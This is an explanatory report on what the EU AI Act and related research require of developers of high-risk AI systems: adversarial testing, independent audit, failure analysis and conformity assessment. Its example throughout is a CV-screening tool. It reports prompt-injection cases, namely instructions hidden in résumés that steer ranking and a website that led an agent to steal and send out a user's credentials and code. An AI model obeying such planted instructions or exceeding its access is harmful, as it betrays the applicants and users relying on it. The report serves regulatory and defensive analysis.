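# Testing, audit and failure analysis of high-risk AI systems: what the law requires of developers

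## What testing and assurance mean, and how a law can require them

A high-risk AI system is one that a law subjects to stricter duties because of what it is used for, such as hiring, credit, policing or a safety function in a product. Laws differ on which systems qualify. The duties may fall on the developer, which builds the system or has it built and puts it on the market under its own name. They may also fall on the deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its own work. A software company that sells a tool for sorting job applications is a developer, and an employer that buys the tool is a deployer.

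Laws on high-risk AI systems often require pre-deployment assurance, which is evidence, gathered and checked before release, that a system meets stated requirements. Three activities can supply much of this evidence. Adversarial testing is an attempt to make a system fail or misbehave by attacking it or giving it difficult inputs. An independent audit is an assessment against stated criteria by a body that did not build the system and reaches its verdict independently of the developer. A documented failure analysis is a written, systematic account of how a system can fail, how likely and severe each failure is, and what the developer does about it.

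One hiring tool can illustrate all three. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) describes a simplified version of such a tool. One software component extracts requirements from the job description and features from each résumé, and another ranks the candidates. A human recruiter reads the applications and the ranking, and may follow or override the ranking. A log records each step.

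### Risk-based regulation

Risk-based regulation sorts AI systems by the harm they could do and matches the duties to the risk. A law that treated all AI alike would either burden spam filters or leave hiring tools almost free of rules. The EU AI Act takes the risk-based approach, and Teichmann (2026) describes its four tiers in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*. The Act prohibits uses with unacceptable risk, allows high-risk uses under extensive duties, mainly requires transparency from limited-risk systems such as chatbots, and leaves the rest largely unregulated. Software that sifts résumés is high-risk.

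Some risk, called residual risk, remains after every safeguard. The Act obliges developers to reduce it to an "acceptable" level. As Teichmann points out, the Act sets no numerical threshold for harms such as bias or intrusion on privacy, so developers, standards bodies and regulators have to decide how much is acceptable.

Duties can apply before release, after it, or both. Before release, a developer may have to test the system, document it or obtain approval. Afterwards, it may have to monitor the system, correct faults and tell an authority about serious incidents, meaning harms or malfunctions grave enough that the law requires a report. Neither set of duties can replace the other. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) warns that an audit that comes only after deployment can delay repairs while harm spreads. But evidence from before release quickly goes out of date,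 because the model, the software around it and users' behaviour all change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

### Adversarial testing

Adversarial testing is also called red teaming. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", and *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) reproduces that definition. *Reality Check* (2025) distinguishes expert red teaming from public exercises, in which ordinary users look for failures that experts might not expect, and from automated testing, in which software generates the attacks.

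For the hiring tool, an attack might be a line in a résumé that instructs the software to shortlist the applicant. A difficult input might just be the same two résumés in reverse order. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tried both on four language models, using 210 artificial résumés for 14 jobs. Requests planted in a résumé succeeded about 96% of the time when the system had no protection against them. Clearly marking which text was the employer's rule and which was the applicant's could cut that to below 6%. All four models picked the stronger of two candidates more often when that candidate came second, and two of them picked the stronger candidate less than half the time when that candidate came first.

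The result of a bias test depends on what the tester measures, because an average can hide very different treatment of individual applicants. When Roy and colleagues compared Indian surnames from protected castes and tribes with other surnames, they found no statistically significant difference overall. But after they removed two qualifications from an IT résumé, one model scored it 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy.

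A test result therefore supports a conclusion only about the conditions that the testers tried. In experiments on discrimination, *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) found that the choice of red team and technique strongly affected how fair a model appeared. Practitioners do not agree on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red teaming, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), which raises the concern that some of it is done for show. If a law requires adversarial testing but doesn't specify how to do it, developers choose the attacks, and that choice can strongly affect the result.

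### Independent audit

A test produces observations, while an audit judges whether the evidence, including test results, is good enough to support a stated claim (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, 2026). For the hiring tool, the claim might be that it gives the same résumé the same score whatever the file format. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022) reports an outside audit that checked this kind of claim for Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that predicted applicants' personalities. Crystal frequently gave the same résumé different scores when it was submitted as a PDF and as plain text.

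Companies also audit themselves. Internal audits can improve a product, but Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not see them as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely publish the results. Brundage and colleagues describe the practice as companies "checking their own homework". They want auditors to disclose financial ties and to work under standard terms, so that a company cannot shop for a favourable auditor. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between audit firms and the industry. Payment is a harder problem to solve, because an auditor paid by the developer has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

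Access matters as much as independence. Owotogbe and colleagues separate three kinds:

- With black-box access, the auditor can only put inputs in and look at what comes out.
- White-box access adds the inside of the model, such as its numerical parameters.
- Outside-the-box access covers code, documents, data and the developer's own test results.

The 2022 auditors treated both products as black boxes. An auditor working this way can show that a tool is unstable but cannot find out whether the developer already knew.

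The word "audit" covers checks of very different strength. For developers of the most capable general-purpose models, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest level the auditor can rule out significant deception by it. In January 2026, they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

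### Documented failure analysis

The standard method for a documented failure analysis is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which grew out of mid-twentieth-century US military engineering. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) sets out the steps. A team lists the system's functions and the ways each could fail. It scores each failure from 1 to 10 on the severity of its effect, the likelihood of its cause and the difficulty of detecting it. A detection score of 10 usually means that the failure is almost impossible to notice. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

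Here are two failures of the hiring tool, with invented scores:

| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool ranks qualified applicants low because their careers followed an unusual path | 8 | 4 | 6 | 192 |
| The tool cannot read a scanned résumé and returns no score | 5 | 6 | 2 | 60 |

The unreadable scan happens more often, but the recruiter sees the blank at once and can open the file by hand. Nobody notices a good applicant ranked at the bottom of the list, so that failure takes priority. If the developer has recruiters read a random sample of low-ranked résumés every week, the difficulty of detection might drop from 6 to 3, which would lower the overall score from 192 to 96. The document records the failure, the scores, the remedy and the new scores, and a reviewer can dispute any of them.

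Difficulty of detection can also dominate the ranking in real cases. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) analyses an AI system that reads medical scans. One error scores 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and the maximum of 10 for difficulty of detection, and multiplying these gives 240. A scan of the wrong type scores only 3 for difficulty of detection, because the output would look more or less obviously faulty.

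The scores are ranks, so multiplying them has no sound mathematical meaning. An 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) gives an example in which scores of 3, 8 and 8 for severity, likelihood and detection multiply to 192, the same number as for the hiring tool. Scores of 8, 3 and 8 also multiply to 192. Raising each severity score by one point changes the results to 256 and 216. Two failures with equal numbers can carry quite different risks, and a small disagreement about one score can reorder the list.

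A team can also leave a failure out altogether. Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams in England analyse the use of two antibiotics, then compared the results with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. Nine of the incidents were of types that neither team had listed, and seven of those nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure. The sample is small and comes from one hospital trust, but the team members worked with these drugs.

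FMEA can also miss failures that arise between parts, because it takes components or functions one at a time. In the hiring tool, a slightly inaccurate ranking and a slightly too trusting recruiter may together shut out a whole group of applicants. Practitioners whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed noticed that FMEA gives no systematic way to think about people interacting with the system. In an alternative method, system theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts map who or what controls each part of the wider system and what feedback the controller receives, then examine how each control action could become unsafe. The interviewees liked its breadth but expected it to need more training and more coordination between teams.

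The method of Broccia and colleagues rates risk with a grid of words instead of multiplying scores. A high-impact hazard is a medium risk if it is rare and a high risk if it is likely. Applied to their example tool, the method identified eight hazards involving both software and people, including recruiters' over-reliance on the ranking. The grid removes the false precision of multiplied scores, but academics who reviewed the method remarked that scoring likelihood and impact is subjective. A law that requires a failure analysis produces a reasoned record that others can challenge, rather than a measurement of risk.

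### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer of the hiring tool might claim that the tool is safe for ranking applicants for office jobs, provided that a recruiter reviews every rejection. The developer would break that claim into smaller ones, such as that hidden instructions do not change the ranking and that recruiters do overrule bad recommendations, and attach evidence to each. Adversarial tests, audit reports and failure analyses can all serve as evidence. The safety case adds the reasoning that connects them to the conclusion, so a reader can see which claims have little support. Some rules on automated vehicles call for a safety case.

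### How strongly a law can require an activity

Laws differ in how firmly they require each activity. The table sets out five levels, illustrated with invented clauses about adversarial testing of the hiring tool.

| Level | What the law does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Required by name | Names the activity and obliges the developer to do it | "The developer shall test the tool against hidden instructions in résumés." |
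| Implied by an outcome | Demands a result that a developer can hardly show without the activity | "The tool shall resist manipulation by applicants." |
| Left to standards or guidance | Sets a general duty and leaves the method to a technical standard or an agency's advice | "The developer shall manage risks in line with recognised standards." |
| Disclosure only | Obliges the developer to state whether it did the activity | "The developer shall publish a summary of any adversarial testing." |
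| Not addressed | Contains no rule on the activity | None |

The same law can sit at different levels of the table for testing, audit and failure analysis, and a higher level does not guarantee a stricter law. A weak test is enough to satisfy a law that only requires testing, whereas a tool that applicants can manipulate breaches the outcome duty however much its developer tested it. But the outcome duty has little effect until somebody checks the outcome. Under a disclosure rule, a developer that did no testing can comply by disclosing that it did none.

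Three questions therefore need answering alongside the level: who sees the result, whether there is a pass mark, and what happens after a failure. They follow closely from *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025), which describes someone as accountable to a body that can demand information, discuss it with them and impose a sanction.

The result may stay in the developer's files, go to a regulator on request, pass to an outside assessor before sale, or reach the public. Wider disclosure is not always better, because many details are confidential and take expertise to interpret. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let a company's board, and in some cases a regulator, read the full audit report, and give the public a summary.

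A pass mark, or acceptance criterion, is the condition a result must meet to count as adequate, such as a minimum accuracy. Without one, a developer may be able to satisfy a testing duty however badly its system performs. When Roy and colleagues deleted the evidence for required qualifications from résumés and had models check for each qualification, the worst model caught 26% of the deletions and the best caught 87%. A developer using either model could truthfully report that it had tested its tool.

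Failing a required test may bar the system from sale, oblige the developer to fix it, expose the developer to a fine, or have no legal consequence. Kun holds that there is no accountability without a sanction, because the sanction compels a developer to answer questions and change the system. If a law requires a test but sets no consequence for failing it, a developer can report the failure and release the system immediately.

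## The EU AI Act: what developers of high-risk systems must test and document

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies the methods of European product-safety law to AI. Before a developer sells a high-risk system or puts it to use, it must make the system meet the Act's requirements and write a technical file showing that it does. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It kept the main testing duties, narrowed the definition of a safety component and simplified the paperwork for smaller companies. It also postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks these changes in the text of the Act.

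### Which systems are high-risk

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment before sale under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or if it is itself such a product. These products include medical devices and lifts.

The 2026 amendment defines "safety component" more precisely. A component has a safety function only if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI used solely for convenience, user assistance, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety does not qualify. A component without a safety function still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. In a lift, AI that detects a person between closing doors is a safety component, while AI that only shortens waiting times is not. AI that tunes a gas boiler for efficiency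 would count if a malfunction could release carbon monoxide. In the regulation's preamble, the European Union justified the change by saying that the old wording risked making too many systems high-risk.

Most of the Act does not apply to AI in cars, aircraft and, since the 2026 amendment, machinery. Sector laws govern these products instead. The European Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028.

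The other way for a system to be classed as high-risk is through the list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Classification depends on the use the developer intends, as described in the system's instructions, advertising and technical file.

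That test is hard to apply to a general-purpose system such as a chatbot, which an employer can use to sort applicants even if the developer never mentions hiring. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on this point, which Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt describe in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Under the draft, a general-purpose system is high-risk unless its developer explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if those materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

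### The exemption that developers apply to themselves

Article 6(3) exempts a system with an Annex III use if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
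- prepare for an assessment that falls under Annex III.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work. A program that only converts CVs into a common layout could therefore be exempt, but one that scores applicants stays high-risk because it evaluates them.

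The developer decides whether its system is exempt, and no authority has to agree beforehand. The developer must write down its reasoning before release, register the system in an EU database and give the reasoning to national authorities on request. The 2026 amendment reduced the information needed for registration but kept these steps. A developer that wrongly exempts its system skips every duty in the table below, and an authority may find out only if it asks for the developer's reasoning.

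### The duties and how firmly they bind

| Provision | What the developer must do | Level of obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Analyse risks in writing and reduce them | Required by name; the method is left to standards |
| Article 9 | Test the system before release | Required by name; the developer sets the pass mark |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Write a technical file that includes test reports | Required by name |
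| Article 15 | Make the system accurate and resilient to errors and attacks | Required as an outcome; adversarial testing is implied |
| Article 17 | Set written procedures for testing and quality control | Required by name; the developer chooses the procedures |
| Article 72 | Plan and carry out monitoring after release | Required by name; the template is guidance |
| Article 73 | Report serious incidents | Required by name |

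None of these articles requires an independent audit. Whether an outside body examines a system depends on its conformity assessment, the procedure for showing before sale that the system meets the requirements.

### Risk management and testing

Article 9 requires a documented risk management system that runs throughout the AI system's life. The developer must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. The developer must also estimate how serious the risks are, both in intended use and under foreseeable misuse, and add any risks that monitoring reveals after release.

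It must then reduce the risks in a set order of preference. It must remove or reduce each risk through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for what it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable". Under the Act, the developer makes the initial judgment.

Article 9 comes close to explicitly requiring a documented failure analysis. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, so the developer has to record what could go wrong, how likely and how severe it is, and what the remedy is. But Article 9 does not prescribe a method, such as failure mode and effects analysis. That method also scores how difficult a failure is to detect. Article 9 has no equivalent, so a developer could satisfy its wording without assessing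 whether anyone would notice an error.

Article 9(3) limits the risk-management duty to risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this leaves out harm from unforeseen behaviour in the real world, although the duty to keep reviewing risks helps. They cite pricing software that researchers found had raised margins at German petrol stations through collusion. That kind of failure appears only when several systems interact, so a developer testing one copy would not see it.

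Article 9 requires the developer to test the system to choose the right safeguards, and to ensure that it performs consistently and complies with the Act's requirements. Some testing must take place before release, and all of it must use metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the developer defined beforehand. This prevents the developer from choosing thresholds to fit the results, though it can still set low ones at the start if it can defend them as appropriate to the system's purpose.

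### Technical documentation

Under Article 11, the developer must complete the technical file before release and keep it up to date. The file must show that the system complies and give authorities and any outside assessor enough information to check that it does. The developer must keep the file available to authorities for ten years after release. Article 11 does not give the public a right to read it.

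Under Annex IV, the technical documentation must describe the system, how the developer built it, the data, and the testing procedures and metrics. It must include the test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. It must also state how accurate the system is overall and for the groups of people it will be used on, describe foreseeable unintended outcomes, cybersecurity measures and the risk management system, and list the standards the developer applied.

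Annex IV requires signed reports of the tests that the developer ran, but it does not specify which tests to run. The signature makes someone answerable for a result, but the reports alone would not reveal that the developer never ran an important test. Small and medium-sized enterprises may use a simplified form, which outside assessors must accept. The 2026 amendment extended this option to somewhat larger companies, called "small mid-caps".

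Deployers receive less information, but Article 13 entitles them to instructions that state the system's tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the known circumstances that could create risks.

### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout their life. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) distinguish robustness, which concerns accidental problems such as noisy data or a change in the kind of inputs the system receives, from cybersecurity, which concerns deliberate attacks. Adversarial testing covers both difficult inputs and attacks, so it is relevant to both requirements.

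It is unclear how robust a system must be. Article 15(1) requires "appropriate" robustness, while Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Nolte and colleagues read the stricter phrase as explaining the looser one. Even so, the developer may take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art, and some risk may remain. For attacks, the Act requires only that systems be "resilient". Nolte and colleagues take this to be a slightly lower standard, because a developer has less control over attackers than over its own errors. The Act requires both technical and organisational measures against errors, but mentions only technical solutions against attacks.

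The Act does not define "consistent" performance either. A developer could measure how much accuracy varies over time, but the Act does not specify how much variation is too much. The Act also regulates whole systems, while much research tests models. Nolte and colleagues conclude that a developer must assess each component and then combine the results. For a hiring tool, testing the language model would not be enough if a faulty file reader dropped half of an applicant's work history before it reached the model.

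The developer also chooses the accuracy metric, which affects how robust the system appears. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 applicants are suitable. On clean CVs, a tool accepts 80 of the suitable applicants and rejects 880 of the other 900, so 96% of its decisions are right. On badly scanned CVs, it accepts only 50 of the suitable applicants and rejects 885 of the others, so 93.5% of its decisions are right. Bad scans therefore lower overall accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points, but they lower the share of suitable applicants the tool finds by 30 points. Article 15 obliges the developer to declare its metrics in the instructions, so a customer who notices which one was used could ask for the other figure.

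### Does Article 15 require adversarial testing?

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures against corruption of the training data or pre-trained components, extraction of confidential information, and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err. They must also address "model flaws", a term that Nolte and colleagues consider vague because it could mean ordinary programming mistakes or any weakness that an attacker can exploit.

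All of this concerns defences. Neither the paragraph nor the short summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page mentions testing. Read alone, the paragraph would allow a developer to install a filter against hidden instructions without ever trying to bypass it.

Other articles make that position hard to defend. Article 9 requires testing to ensure that the system meets all the requirements, including resilience to attack. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the level of cybersecurity "against which the high-risk AI system has been tested and validated". A developer would struggle to state that level honestly if nobody had tried to attack the system.

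There are still good arguments that the Act does not firmly require adversarial testing of high-risk systems. Lawmakers named adversarial testing in Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models, so its absence from Article 15 looks deliberate. The words "where appropriate" let a developer argue that a particular attack is irrelevant to its product. A developer might also count a scan for known software weaknesses as its security test, although this would reveal little about how a language model responds to a CV written to manipulate it.

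Under a paragraph that the 2026 amendment added to Article 42, a system also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, a general EU law on the security of digital products. According to the preamble, this applies only as far as the developer's declaration under that law covers those requirements.

On balance, Article 15 implies adversarial testing because it requires systems to resist attack. A developer whose system takes inputs from strangers can hardly show that resistance without trying some attacks. But the Act does not specify the kinds of attack, the skill of the attackers, the number of attempts or the success rate that counts as a failure. The high-risk duties do not yet apply, so courts and regulators have not had to settle how much testing is enough.

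People who turn the Act into practical checks tend to fill this gap from other sources. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) matched the Act's requirements to verification methods. For resistance to attacks, they chose red teaming, which they took from earlier research and a manual for AI auditors. Their other tests for Article 15 include extreme workloads and deliberately injected faults. They offer the mapping as a reference, and developers have no legal duty to follow it.

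### Why the list of attacks fits AI agents poorly

An AI agent pursues a goal through a series of actions, often using other software, with little human supervision. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 15's list of attacks is a poor fit for agents because it describes tampering with data, a model or an input at a particular point. An attacker can also lead an agent through steps that each look harmless and cause damage only when combined.

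One of their examples begins with an attack that does fit the list. Attackers hid instructions in a website, and Google's Antigravity agent followed them, stole a user's credentials and code, and sent them out. The hidden text was a hostile input, but the harm came from what the agent did next with the access it had. To find such a weakness, a tester has to give the agent realistic tools and watch it work through a whole task rather than only check single answers.

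The accuracy requirement has a similar problem, because there may be no single correct answer to score an agent against. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, for example, may have to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. Gardhouse and colleagues find robustness more useful, because it concerns whether behaviour stays stable as conditions change. But they object that Article 15 mainly suggests backups and fail-safe plans, which help when a component breaks but not when a working agent pursues its goal in an unintended way.

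The criticism is stronger against the guidance than against the legal coverage, because the list is not exhaustive and the general duty to resist attack applies to any high-risk agent. But a developer could work through every item on the list without testing its agent on a long task.

### Quality management, monitoring and incident reports

Article 17 requires the developer to have written policies that set out which examinations and tests it carries out before, during and after development, and how often. The developer must also state which managers and staff are responsible for what and, where it does not fully apply the official standards, how it will meet the requirements instead. The Act does not set a minimum frequency or list of tests, and the effort may be proportionate to the developer's size. An inspector can still compare the written procedure with the test reports to check whether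 the developer followed it.

Under Article 72, the developer must collect and analyse data on how the system performs after release. The plan for doing so is part of the technical file, so it must exist before release. The 2026 amendment dropped the idea of a compulsory template for the plan. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027.

Article 73 requires the developer to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could qualify. The developer generally has 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure.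 Most reports go to national authorities. If the same company built both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, the report usually goes to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

Incident reports depend on someone noticing the harm. A rejected applicant rarely knows how the software ranked the others, so discrimination may go unreported unless the developer monitors the rankings for it.

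### What the draft standard on risk management adds

The Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards. The main one for Article 9 is prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). The European standards bodies issued this draft for comment in May 2026, and it may change. Using it would be voluntary, but a developer that follows a finished and officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply.

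The draft would make the records of risk work more definite. It has clauses on a risk management plan, a test plan, test reporting and a risk management file, which contains the records that the process produces. The test plan describes the purpose of the tests and how and when the developer will run them. Because the plan belongs in the file, a reviewer could compare the planned tests with the reported ones.

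The draft standard also requires the developer to set objective criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable. One annex covers the evidence for those criteria, and another covers fundamental rights, where the acceptable level of risk is especially hard to express as a number. The draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels", which the Act also leaves open, so the developer still sets them, using the draft's procedure.

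Two of the draft's definitions affect adversarial testing. A note states that foreseeable misuse can be intentional, so a developer could not limit its analysis to honest mistakes. A recruiter who deliberately uses a tool to screen out older applicants would be one case to consider. But the draft's definition of testing covers design specifications and user guides as well as working software, so "testing" does not necessarily mean that anyone has attacked a running system.

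### Example: a CV-screening tool built on a language model

Suppose a software company builds a CV-screening tool on a language model from another supplier. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, studied this kind of product with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Like the hiring tool described earlier, their version scores each applicant against the job and leaves the final decision to recruiters.

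Recruitment is an Annex III use, and scoring applicants is profiling, so the company cannot claim the exemption. The company, not the model's supplier, must show that the finished tool complies. The table lists what the company's technical file must contain and what the law lets it leave out.

| Subject | The file must contain | The file may lawfully lack |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Foreseeable harms such as discrimination, with their likelihood, severity and remedies | A failure mode and effects analysis, or any other named method |
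| Accuracy | Metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, signed test reports, and accuracy for relevant groups | A minimum accuracy set by law |
| Errors | Evidence that the tool copes with problems such as poor scans and unusual layouts | A standard set of difficult CVs |
| Attacks | The cybersecurity measures and evidence that the tool resists manipulation | A report from a red team, inside or outside the company |
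| Monitoring | A plan for collecting and analysing data after release | The Commission's template |

The row on attacks is the hardest to apply. Applicants may submit CVs, but they have no authority to tell the software whom to shortlist, so instructions hidden in a CV fit the Act's description of an attack fairly well. In the experiments by Roy and colleagues, such instructions nearly always worked against an unprotected model, and a simple defence could stop most of them. A company that knew this but did not test its own tool against the attack would find it hard to call the remaining risk acceptable.

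The company could reply that the Act measures compliance against the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The draft standard defines this as accepted good practice, which does not necessarily include the latest experimental research. That defence would weaken as the attack became better known. It also concerns only how thoroughly the company must test, and the company would still have to make the tool resilient.

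A company that is willing to comply may still lack the information it needs. Punzi and colleagues point out that the supplier of a closed model may keep technical details secret, and that open models can also be hard to interpret. Under Article 25 as amended, the company and the supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the company needs to comply. If the company instead turns a finished general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, into a CV screener, the original developer must disclose known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one.

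Even with full information, the company would have to decide how much manipulation to tolerate. It might decide that at most 5% of hidden instructions may succeed, measure 3% and release the tool, while a competitor might set the limit at 20%, measure 15% and release its tool as well. Both companies' files could contain a threshold fixed in advance, a signed report and a passing result. Neither the Act nor the draft standard gives a figure, so an authority that objected to the competitor's tool would have to argue that 20% was never an appropriate limit.

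## The EU AI Act: who checks a high-risk system before it is sold

For most uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, nobody outside the company has to examine a system before it is sold. The developer of the CV-screening tool, for example, would judge its own test results against its own thresholds and then start selling. Other systems, including facial recognition and many medical devices, need an outside check. Article 43 of the Act determines which procedure applies.

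Notified bodies carry out the outside checks. These are organisations, usually private testing or certification companies, that EU states have designated to perform conformity assessments.

| System | Procedure | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice | Annex VI | The developer alone |
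| Annex III, point 1: biometrics, if the developer has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the developer chooses | The developer alone, or a notified body |
| Biometrics in all other cases | Annex VII | A notified body |
| Products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices | The procedure in the product's own law, with additions from Annex VII | Depends on the product |

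The European Commission can write technical requirements, called common specifications, when suitable standards are missing. Section A of Annex I covers products to which the AI Act's requirements apply directly. Section B covers products such as cars and aircraft, which their own sector's laws govern instead. If a system falls under both Section A and the list of uses in Annex III, the developer follows the procedure for the product.

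The developer must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment do not require a new one.

### Internal control under Annex VI

Under Annex VI, the developer makes three checks. It verifies that its quality management system (its written procedures for design, testing and quality control) meets Article 17. It examines the technical file to decide whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements. Finally, it verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after release match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU law, and, for most Annex III uses, registers the system in an EU database.

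None of these steps requires a new test. The CV-screening company would reread the reports it had already written. If it found a failure, it would have to fix the tool before selling it, but no outsider would learn of the failure. National authorities can ask for the file later, but a careless declaration carries a legal risk only if they do.

The check also happens only once. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) notes that Annex VI contains no equivalent of the repeated audits in Annex VII. The four authors work for the German Accreditation Body, which assesses whether testing and certification organisations are competent, but they write in their own names.

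The Commission can move the uses in points 2 to 8 to the outside procedure without a new law. It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity for the extra work.

### Assessment by a notified body under Annex VII

The procedure in Annex VII has two parts. The notified body audits the developer's quality management system, and it examines the technical file of the AI system. Its powers go well beyond reading documents:

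- It can get full access to the training, validation and test data where it needs them for the assessment.
- It can demand more evidence or further tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if the developer's tests do not satisfy it.
- As a last resort, when other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient, it can get access to the trained model and its parameters.

Assessment by a notified body under Annex VII is the closest the Act comes to requiring an independent audit of a high-risk system. Annex VII does not mention adversarial testing, but a notified body that suspects a face-recognition system could be fooled by a printed photograph can order an attack or carry one out. Under this procedure, unlike internal control, the notified body decides whether the developer's threshold was too low.

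If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate valid for up to four years for Annex III uses and five for products. If the system fails, the notified body refuses the certificate and gives its reasons. A developer whose training data caused the failure must retrain the system before applying again. After approval, the notified body audits the quality management system periodically and may test the AI system again. The developer must also tell the notified body about planned changes that could affect compliance.

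The developer pays for the assessment. Jacobs and colleagues report that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting this work to private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess. The main safeguard is accreditation, in which a public authority checks and monitors the notified body's competence and impartiality.

Jacobs and colleagues also examined whether the accreditation rules suit AI. For Annex VII, European accreditation bodies prefer a standard for organisations that certify products, because the work covers a technical file as well as management procedures. For some products, they prefer a standard for auditors of management systems, with an added requirement for product knowledge. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that these rules ensure adequate competence, but they criticise the procedures that notified bodies have to follow.

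### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a developer follows one, the law presumes that its system meets the requirements that the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, public authorities then have the burden of proving that the system does not meet them.

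Suppose an authority thinks a hiring tool performs poorly on scanned CVs. If the developer had followed a cited standard on robustness, the authority would have to show that the tool still didn't meet the legal requirements. Without such a standard, the developer would have to justify its own methods.

Before a standard can give rise to the presumption, the European Commission requests it, and the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC draft and publish it. The Commission then reviews the finished standard and cites it only if the assessment is positive, as it explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman's inquiry into how open and inclusive the process is. An annex to each cited standard shows which clauses correspond to which legal requirements. In its request for the AI standards, the Commission said that the presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers.

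The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025 that it later moved to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment.

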